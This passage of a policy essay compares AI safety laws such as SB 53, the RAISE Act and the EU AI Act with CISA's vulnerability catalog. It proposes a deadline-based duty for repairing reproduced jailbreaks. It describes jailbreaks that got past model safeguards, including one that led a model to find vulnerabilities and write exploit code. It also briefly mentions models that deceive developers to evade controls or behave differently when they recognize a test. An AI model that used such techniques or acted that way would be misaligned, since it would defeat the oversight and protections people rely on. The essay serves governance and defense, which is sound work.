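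A narrow mandate's list must also be short enough for agency staff to handle. Once the required repairs take up all of an agency's staff time, each new entry delays another listed repair or work that is not on the list. An agency without a reliable inventory would probably gain more from finding its machines than from another deadline.

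## How concrete today's AI safety duties are

Most AI safety laws let each developer write its own safety plan, as a process framework does, but set fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. The main duties as of early December 2026 come from four sources:

- **SB 53** is a California law on the most powerful AI models. It took effect on 1 January 2026.
- **The RAISE Act** is a similar New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.
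- **The EU AI Act** has duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.
- **The White House Accord on Super Intelligence** is a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026.

Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

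The table applies the three tests of a narrow mandate to each duty. The last column shows whether the duty responds to harm that has already happened.

| Duty | Specific object? | Date? | Outside check? | Observed harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEV catalog entry, for comparison | Yes, one flaw | Yes | Mostly | Yes, or an attempted attack |
| SB 53 and RAISE: safety framework | No, the developer chooses its measures | Yearly review in California | Of publication, but not of quality | No |
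| SB 53: report on each new model | Yes, seven basic facts | By the model's release | Yes | No |
| SB 53: incident report | Partly, four kinds of incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only if someone else reveals the incident | Mostly, since three of the four kinds require harm |
| RAISE: incident report | Partly | 72 hours | Only if someone else reveals the incident | Mostly |
| EU: test models and reduce systemic risks | No | No end date | By regulators, but not the public | No |
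| EU: nudification ban | Yes for apps built for this purpose, partly for others | 2 December 2026 | Mostly | Yes |
| Accord: hire an outside auditor | Partly, with no set scope | 31 December 2026 | Of the hiring, but not of the audit's quality | Partly |
| Accord: minimum control standards | No, each company sets its own | 31 January 2027 | Only if the company publishes them | Partly |

### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

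SB 53 is precise about whom it covers. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The law is much less precise about what these companies must do to make their models safe. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers learned in training).

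California leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. So a developer could presumably comply with the section on outside assessors by explaining that it makes little use of them.

The words "comply with" give the duty some force, because the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. But a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious company has a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

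Outsiders have little access that would help them judge whether a company follows its framework. An earlier version of the bill required yearly third-party audits starting in 2030. Legislators chose that date to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another California Assembly analysis. The final law does not require audits. It requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of models, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule".

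The report that accompanies each new model is much easier to check. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Anyone can see whether these seven facts are there, but they reveal little about whether the model is dangerous. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. The public can confirm that a summary exists, but would need the underlying tests to know whether it is accurate.

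### New York and the EU

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act closer to SB 53 and clarified what companies must publish, but they still leave most safety decisions to the developer. The final act also omits the third-party audits that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

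The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models follow a similar pattern. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) summarizes them as testing the models, assessing and reducing "systemic" risks, and reporting serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. Developers that sign it write their own safety framework, including the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

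EU regulators have more power to check these documents than California's do, because they can demand information and evaluate a model themselves. The Commission began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On the same day, the act began requiring chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI, and developers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. An outsider can check compliance with the chatbot rule by starting a conversation.

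### Incident reports with fixed deadlines

SB 53 is far more exact about reporting. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident "within 15 days of discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York allows 72 hours to report an incident. The EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the 2025 code of practice turned this into deadlines that depend on the harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

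Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that someone has stolen a model's weights and that the theft has led to a death. If the danger has passed and all three sets of rules apply, the deadlines are:

| Rule | When the clock starts | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| New York | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 4 March, if it does so immediately |
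| EU code | When the developer learns of the model's involvement | 6 March, because of the breach |
| California | When the developer discovers the incident | 16 March |

The starting point for New York's 72-hour deadline comes from Hochul's memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes. That starting point could matter more than the deadline's length. If the developer investigated for two weeks before deciding that the event qualified, its 72 hours would end on 18 March, two days after California's deadline.

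### What counts as an incident

A hard deadline is useful only if the right events trigger it. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
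- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A thief could therefore steal a leading model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody had yet been hurt. CISA's bar for adding a vulnerability to its catalog is much lower, since failed attacks count. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition that includes thefts that damage property, but the reporting deadline does not apply to those thefts.

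*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, called that a mistake. Under the law's definitions, if an AI system's cyberattack injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, it is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer in a dangerous way.

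Even when an incident clearly qualifies, the state may not find out that a developer failed to report it. CISA can scan an agency's servers, but California has no equivalent way to look for incidents inside an AI company and depends on harm that outsiders can see or on tips from the public and employees. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law, while the final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. New York may therefore have the shorter deadline but be less likely to learn that a company has missed it.

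The public will see even less, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law and, from January 2027, will publish only a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. This secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking how well the rule works.

### The ban on nudification apps

The EU ban on AI "nudifier" apps comes closest to a catalog entry. It followed global outrage in 2026 over nude images that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, made of people without their consent (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). EU negotiators agreed on the ban in May, and three new provisions took effect on 2 December (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*).

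The same regulation gave companies up to 16 more months to meet the act's broader duties for high-risk systems, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The EU agreed on a narrow rule against a familiar harm while postponing more general rules.

But part of the ban is not narrow. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes two ways a seller could break the rule that negotiators agreed in May. The seller could sell an AI system whose purpose is to create such images or child sexual abuse material, or sell one without "reasonable safety measures" to prevent this.

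An inspector can often recognize a purpose-built app from its advertising. But Grok is a general chatbot, so the case that prompted the ban would probably fall under the vaguer part. Testers could ask a chatbot to undress consenting adults in photographs, and if it complied even once, that would show its safeguards can fail. Regulators would still have to decide whether those safeguards were reasonable. Testing for child abuse material is harder, because in many countries producing it is a crime even for a tester.

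### The White House Accord

The Accord now has firm dates but leaves most of the content to the companies. It had no deadlines when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it on 29 September 2026. It set out four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

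*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

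Stan points out that the companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, ask it to examine one minor system over the next two years, and still meet the deadline. Each company also sets its own minimum for the January standards. Because the tasks are undefined, the deadlines mainly show whether a company has started.

The Accord is voluntary and "morally binding," so companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. BOD 22-01 had no fines either, but it was legally binding. Political pressure and the possibility of later federal legislation could still push the companies to comply while the administration is paying attention.

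The Accord was signed during public alarm about AI systems involved in hacking, and it partly responds to those events. It includes protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But a general promise to have controls does not specify which failure a company must prevent.

### The argument for starting with principles

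Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with broad principles, such as that the most advanced AI systems "should be safe and secure". They would add more rules, such as requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular procedure, as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise.

According to the 2024 advice, how specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and whether companies' interests match the public's. These factors differ between safety practices, and current law follows this advice quite closely.

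| Practice | Advice from Schuett and colleagues | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on models and incidents | Quite specific | Listed facts and fixed deadlines in California |
| Marking AI-generated content | Rather specific | Machine-readable marks in the EU |
| Securing model weights | In between | California developers describe their own practices |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Abstract for now | California developers set their own thresholds |
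| Preventing misuse | Quite abstract | "Reasonable safety measures" in the EU's nudification ban |

The argument for not prescribing test procedures is that the science is young and a model's full abilities are hard to bring out. The best technique can differ between models, and a developer's own staff usually know their model best. A government that fixed a procedure too early could require every company to run a test that misses the danger.

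However, they recommended broad principles together with close supervision. Regulators would examine a developer's practices and correct inadequate ones. They might also require a structured argument, with evidence, that a new system is safe enough to release. Some regulators, they suggested, could work permanently in developers' offices. SB 53 has the flexible wording but very little of this supervision, so it is weak even by the standards of people who favor broad principles.

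### The case for specific rules sooner

Schuett and colleagues worry that prescribing safety practices too early would not reduce overall risk to an acceptable level. But a narrow rule can be useful without doing that, because a government can use it to address one well-understood harm and leave the rest to principles. The EU can ban nudification apps without a complete theory of AI risk, just as CISA ordered agencies to fix Log4Shell without a complete theory of computer security.

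*From Principles to Rules* allows for this, since it recommends choosing the level of detail separately for each requirement. The disagreement is therefore over how many requirements are ready to become rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers have commercial reasons to underinvest in safety, but think this could support either approach. A company might exploit a vague principle, or satisfy the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. The vague principle seems the greater danger where nobody inspects the company, because a regulator with few staff can enforce a clear rule more easily.

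Specific wording also makes a rule's mistakes easier to see. The hacking case revealed a gap in SB 53's definition of an incident only about eight months after the law took effect. If the law had told developers to report anything "serious", the company and the state might have argued for months about whether the hack qualified. But a broad duty might have led to a report in the meantime, so this advantage matters little unless the government corrects the rule quickly.

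The history of nuclear power shows the risk of setting detailed rules too early. American regulators began with specific requirements for power plants. Many considered these too burdensome, and they did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. From the 1990s, regulators moved toward broader principles. They also started in a stronger position than AI regulators, because the technology came from the military and the government at first knew more about it than industry did.

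The most important replies since 2024 have come from governments. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced its next steps toward mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California is thus moving from principles to rules, as Schuett and colleagues expected, but alarm over "rogue AI incidents" prompted the order, not agreement among experts on the best safety practices.

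How quickly a government can correct a rule depends on who writes the details. Schuett and colleagues note that legislation usually takes the longest to update. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Changing what counts as a critical safety incident would take a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, reports that New York has given rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The state may therefore be able to add detail without returning to the legislature. Neither state can yet update its rules as quickly as CISA updates the catalog.

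## Writing an AI safety duty as a list with deadlines

A catalog entry combines an identifier for one flaw, evidence of exploitation, a known fix, a deadline and a repair that outsiders can check. Ordinary security flaws in AI software already have all of these. Model thefts, accidents involving models and prompts that get past a model's safeguards have only some of them.

### AI software already in the catalog

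CISA can use its existing kinds of rules for flaws in software used to build and run AI systems. For example, CVE-2025-3248 affected Langflow, a tool for assembling AI applications from ready-made parts. The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. According to GCVE, CISA added it to the catalog on 5 May 2025 and gave agencies until 26 May to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product.

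The flaw's official record, MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE*, includes CISA's ratings that attackers were exploiting the flaw, could automate the exploit, and could gain total control through it. Agencies had 21 days to fix it in 2025. If CISA listed a flaw with the same ratings under BOD 26-04, they would have three days to fix it and check for intruders, even on an internal server.

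CISA has since listed at least two more Langflow flaws. Agencies had to fix one by 8 April 2026, according to Qualys' *CISA Added Langflow Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. The other flaw affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). An agency that had moved to version 1.3.0 to fix the original flaw therefore still had this one.

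CISA has since added flaws in other AI tools to the catalog. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists one in LiteLLM, which passes requests to models from different companies. On 23 November, 0dayNews recorded a new entry for MONAI Label, a program that helps people annotate medical images.

These entries protect the machine but not the people a model's answers might harm. For example, a fully patched Langflow server can still run a model that helps someone plan an attack.

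### What an identifier would refer to

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block harmful requests and answers. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards, and a safeguard failure occurs when one works.

CVE IDs do not cover most safeguard failures. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but fall outside the CVE Program's definition. NVIDIA supplies AI models, so it has an interest in keeping them out of the CVE system, but its distinction matches how CISA has used the catalog so far.

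The CVE Program could still be a useful model for dividing the work. More than 530 organizations can assign IDs within their own areas (GovExec, 2026). A CISA official said in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Their participation would help with flaws in their software, but they could not assign IDs to safeguard failures unless the program widened its definition of a vulnerability.

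The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is already a separate list of AI flaws, each with its own ID. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found only 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023. AVID also covers only flaws that come from a system's development, not from its use.

An ID also has to refer to something definite. A patch number usually shows whether a server has a software flaw, but the same AI model can behave differently on the developer's website and inside another company's product, because each may have its own safeguards. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need the model, its version, the service and the user's location to fix a problem. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. An entry for a safeguard failure should therefore name the model version, the affected services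 and the kind of help the safeguards should have blocked.

### How reports reach developers

Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while a MITRE form had 53. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in several forms, and the researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

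Their response, FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required questions. It turns the answers into a standard machine-readable file, which the reporter can send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The form builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors. It accepts reports of a very wide range of flaws, including anything that lets a system violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety or security.

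That definition suits a reporting form but is too broad for a compulsory list, because a developer and a regulator could argue indefinitely about an implicit policy. CISA likewise separates nomination from listing.

Many developers lack even the first stage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, both required researchers to sign agreements that restrict what they can publish, even after a fix. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics and got only an automated reply.

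They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. If so, starting the repair deadline when a developer acknowledges a report would give the developer another reason not to reply. The deadline should instead run from the date a public body delivers the report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do that job. It would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer, give them a limited time to fix it and publish how long fixes take. They argue this would give regulators a basis for compulsory deadlines. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and might well have a role in such a system, but the gaps they describe are consistent with the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

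### Evidence of use

Outsiders can observe many attacks on software, but they rarely see misuse of an AI model, because the conversation takes place on the developer's servers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a terrorist group, trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports are good evidence that misuse happens, but a regulator cannot tell from them which failure in which model to put on a list.

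If the list required evidence of real misuse, it would depend mostly on the companies it regulated for that evidence. A developer that searched its logs carefully would have more entries than one that did not look.

A successful demonstration by researchers should also count for more than it does in CISA's catalog, because anyone with an account can use a jailbreak on a public model, while an exploit for a software flaw is useless to an attacker who cannot reach a vulnerable machine. But many jailbreaks produce only what a search engine would, so a list that accepted demonstrations would need a way to exclude the trivial ones.

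Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would grade jailbreaks by severity. Anthropic drafted one, a scale from 0 to 4, with industry partners. The other, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The table compares the questions used to grade jailbreaks in each proposal with those CISA asks about software flaws under BOD 26-04.

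| Question | CISA | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Total or partial control | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Not asked | Breadth | Universality |
| How little effort does an attack take? | Whether attackers can automate it | Ease of weaponization | Not asked |
| Does it still work in long conversations or tasks? | Not asked | Not asked | Depth |
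| How easily can others get the technique? | Not asked | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Can the public reach the target? | Exposure | Not asked | Not asked |
| Has anyone used it in an attack? | Catalog listing | Not asked | Not asked |

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modeled its scale on CVSS, so AI companies are starting with the kind of measure that CISA found insufficient in 2021. Anthropic says it would respond immediately to a jailbreak causing devastating damage, but lesser misuse does not automatically raise the score.

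The grade can fall over time, unlike a CVSS base score. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, that finding would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the grade is zero. A legal duty would need to use the grade as of the day of the notice. Otherwise a developer could wait for its competitors' models to catch up and then argue that its failure no longer mattered.

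### The Fable 5 order

The US government has already forced a developer to repair a safeguard failure, though without a published procedure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and that in one case it wrote code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

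Fortune (2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could use such a jailbreak. Anthropic considered the failure minor because weaker models already public could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

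While the order was still in force, CNAS called for a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce and grade reported jailbreaks. In June the government had no published threshold for acting or test for ending the order. The agreement that followed was also vague. According to a letter from the Commerce Secretary described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic reportedly agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", which doesn't specify what must be fixed or by when.

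Anthropic also had to invent its repair, whereas an agency fixing a flaw listed in the catalog usually just installs an update that someone else has written. Having to invent the repair makes a fixed deadline harder to meet. However, a developer can change a model on its own servers for all users at once, without waiting for thousands of administrators to patch their machines.

Experts disagree about how long such repairs should take. Google has said they require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Published repair times would help settle the argument, but until they exist, any specific deadline is partly a guess.

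### An illustrative duty

The following duty is an illustration, not an existing law or a proposal from any of these sources.

> When the institute has reproduced a serious safeguard failure, it sends the developer a numbered notice naming the model version, the affected services and the kind of help the model must not give. Within 14 days, the developer must stop the failure on all of those services. The institute then makes 300 independent attempts to obtain the prohibited help, using variations the developer has not seen. The developer passes if every attempt fails and the model still answers an agreed share of legitimate requests. A developer that has not passed by the deadline must switch off the affected function, or restrict it to approved users, until it passes.

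"The institute" could be CAISI or a similar public body in another country. The 14 days match the middle deadline in CISA's table and are a little shorter than the Fable 5 order. The last paragraph copies the catalog's rule that an agency must stop using a product it cannot fix.

The check on legitimate requests is needed because a model that refused everything would pass the first test. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. If a model receives a million harmless requests a day, a repair that blocks an extra 1 percent of them blocks 10,000 more requests a day.

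### What 300 failed attempts can prove

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* is 1 percent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. A model for which *p* is 1 percent or more would therefore pass the test less than 5 percent of the time, so a pass shows with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below about 1 percent.

As a rule of thumb, *n* attempts without a success put the rate below 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 attempts.

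The same arithmetic can be hard on the developer:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A developer that reduced failures to 0.5 percent, half the limit, would still fail the test 78 percent of the time. To pass reliably, it would have to do far better than the duty appears to require. A repair described as "over 99 percent" could almost certainly fail the test or almost certainly pass it. The institute could make the test more forgiving by allowing one success in 473 attempts, which supports the same 1 percent limit.

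The attempts must also be independent. Suppose the institute tries 30 variations ten times each, and the model responds the same way every time it sees a given variation. The 300 attempts then count as only 30, and a perfect result shows only that the failure rate is below 9.5 percent.

Repeated testing also makes it easier to pass by chance. A model with a 1 percent failure rate has a 4.9 percent chance of passing a single test, but a 22 percent chance of passing at least one of five. The institute should limit how often a developer can retake the test without changing its safeguards, or require more attempts in each test.

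Even a pass earned honestly applies only to the model version, service and range of variations that the institute tested. A low failure rate can still allow a lot of misuse. At a rate of 0.9 percent, about 90 of 10,000 attempts by attackers would succeed.

### Objections to the duty

A repair to an AI system may be only partial. A software update can remove a faulty line of code, but a classifier that blocks one set of prompts may miss a reworded version. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Testing the repair on variations the developer has not seen reduces this problem, since the developer could not pass by blocking only the exact words in the report. Software repairs can also be incomplete, as the first Log4j patch was.

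The number of other jailbreaks that work matters more. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend over $14,000 to find one. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every area tested. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks across the two weakest models.

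A list is a poor remedy for a model with many known jailbreaks. If it had 300 and the institute issued five notices a month, the repairs would take five years. CISA's catalog is useful because attackers ignore most software flaws, and nobody has shown that the same is true of jailbreaks. A list would work better for a model whose safeguards are already strong enough that new failures are rare.

An attacker can also switch to another company's model. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, so a notice to one developer would have done little to limit an attacker. The institute should therefore also test a reported technique on competing models, as CNAS recommends, and send a notice to each developer whose model fails.

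Publishing an entry might teach attackers the technique. This is a smaller risk for software, because users need enough information to find and install a patch. With a hosted model, only the developer has to know how the jailbreak works. The public entry could list the model, the general kind of harm, the deadline and the test result, while the institute kept the prompts confidential. However, outside researchers could not repeat the test until the institute released more detail.

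The institute's confidential files would be an attractive target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues warn of this danger and designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally. A regulator would need to keep some test material to prove that a developer had failed. Once a case was closed, it could delete the most dangerous prompts and keep only the results.

A model may also behave more safely when it recognizes a test, so the institute should make its attempts look like ordinary use.

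The most serious limitation is that a list of observed harms omits catastrophes that have never happened. The illustrative duty partly addresses this by accepting a demonstration in place of an attack. BOD 26-04 is a precedent, since it gives agencies three days to fix some public-facing flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. But someone still has to discover and demonstrate the danger first. For dangers that nobody has thought to test, governments have to rely on broader duties, such as requiring developers to assess their models before release.

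Finally, a developer's safety staff might spend so much time on listed failures that they neglect more important work, as agencies might with the catalog.

### Protecting model weights

A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. The simplest narrow duty against such theft would require developers to repair every flaw in CISA's catalog, by CISA's deadlines, on any machine that stores the weights or can open them. The identifiers, evidence and deadlines already exist, and so do most of the fixes.

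Only the outside check is missing, because CISA's external scans would not reach most of these machines. The law would have to give inspectors access or require developers to send scan results, as agencies do. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm that developers had included every relevant machine.

The duty would not stop an employee from stealing the weights or an attacker from using an unknown flaw. A second list could name protections against both, such as requiring a colleague's approval before anyone can copy the weights. As with multi-factor authentication, the rule should cover every account, and an inspector could test a sample of accounts by trying to copy the weights without approval.

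Evidence that attackers have used a weakness is scarcer for AI developers than for software flaws, because developers have reasons to keep thefts secret. A regulator would have to rely partly on expert judgment to choose which protections to require, and could not easily tell which ones had stopped an attack.

### Reporting incidents

Several laws already set deadlines for incident reporting, and the incident is the evidence of harm. The duty is only to report, so no repair is necessary. However, regulators lack a common way to identify incidents and a good way to find the ones that companies don't report.

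FLARE-AI's format could help with the first problem. Its opening questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. If California, New York and the EU accepted one format with a shared case number, a developer could send the same facts to all three, and regulators could tell that the reports described the same event. Longpre and colleagues do not present FLARE-AI as a tool for legal compliance, so regulators would have to adapt it.

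Reports from outsiders could provide a rough check on whether developers report their incidents. Suppose outsiders tell a regulator about 20 incidents at one company that meet the legal definition, and the company has already reported 12 of them. This suggests the company reports about 60 percent of qualifying incidents. The true share might be lower, because outsiders mostly notice the incidents that are hardest to hide, which a company is also more likely to report. The regulator could still investigate the eight unreported incidents.

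Such reports would also provide evidence for a list of safeguard failures. If several incidents involved the same technique, the institute would have reason to reproduce it and send notices before it spread further.

### Which duties are ready

Governments could write some of these duties now, while others depend on measurements that do not yet exist.

| Duty | Ready? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
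| Fix catalog flaws in AI software and on machines that hold weights | Yes | Everything exists except an outside check at private developers |
| Run a public channel for safeguard reports and reply by a set date | Yes | A regulator can send a report and wait for the reply |
| Report named kinds of incident by a deadline | Yes | Laws already do this, though missing reports are hard to find |
| Repair a reproduced safeguard failure | As a trial | The retest works, but the severity grade and the deadline lack an agreed basis |
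| Keep a model's safeguards above a minimum strength | Not yet | Results depend heavily on the tester's methods |
| Prevent a catastrophe of a kind that has never occurred | No | Nobody can name the object or the fix in advance |
| Repair copies of a model that others have downloaded | No | The developer cannot reach them |

The duty to reply to reports would be a small burden and would address the silence that Barton-Cooper encountered. It would not require anyone to agree on how dangerous a jailbreak is.

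A trial of the repair duty could begin without penalties. The institute would send notices, retest the models and publish how long each developer took to make repairs. After a year or two, a government could base the deadline on actual repair times, and would know how often repaired failures came back.

Setting a minimum strength for safeguards is further off. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update*, a summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report, adds that outsiders struggle to verify companies' safety commitments.

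FAR.AI has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, based on defenses that some developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. Procurement would be a sensible place to start, because a buyer can refuse a product without proving that its maker broke the law. But FAR.AI says passing is "not a certificate of safety". Its dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and little expertise, and for some models a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A law that set the minimum at $10,000 would therefore also have to specify whose tools and how much skill that figure assumes.
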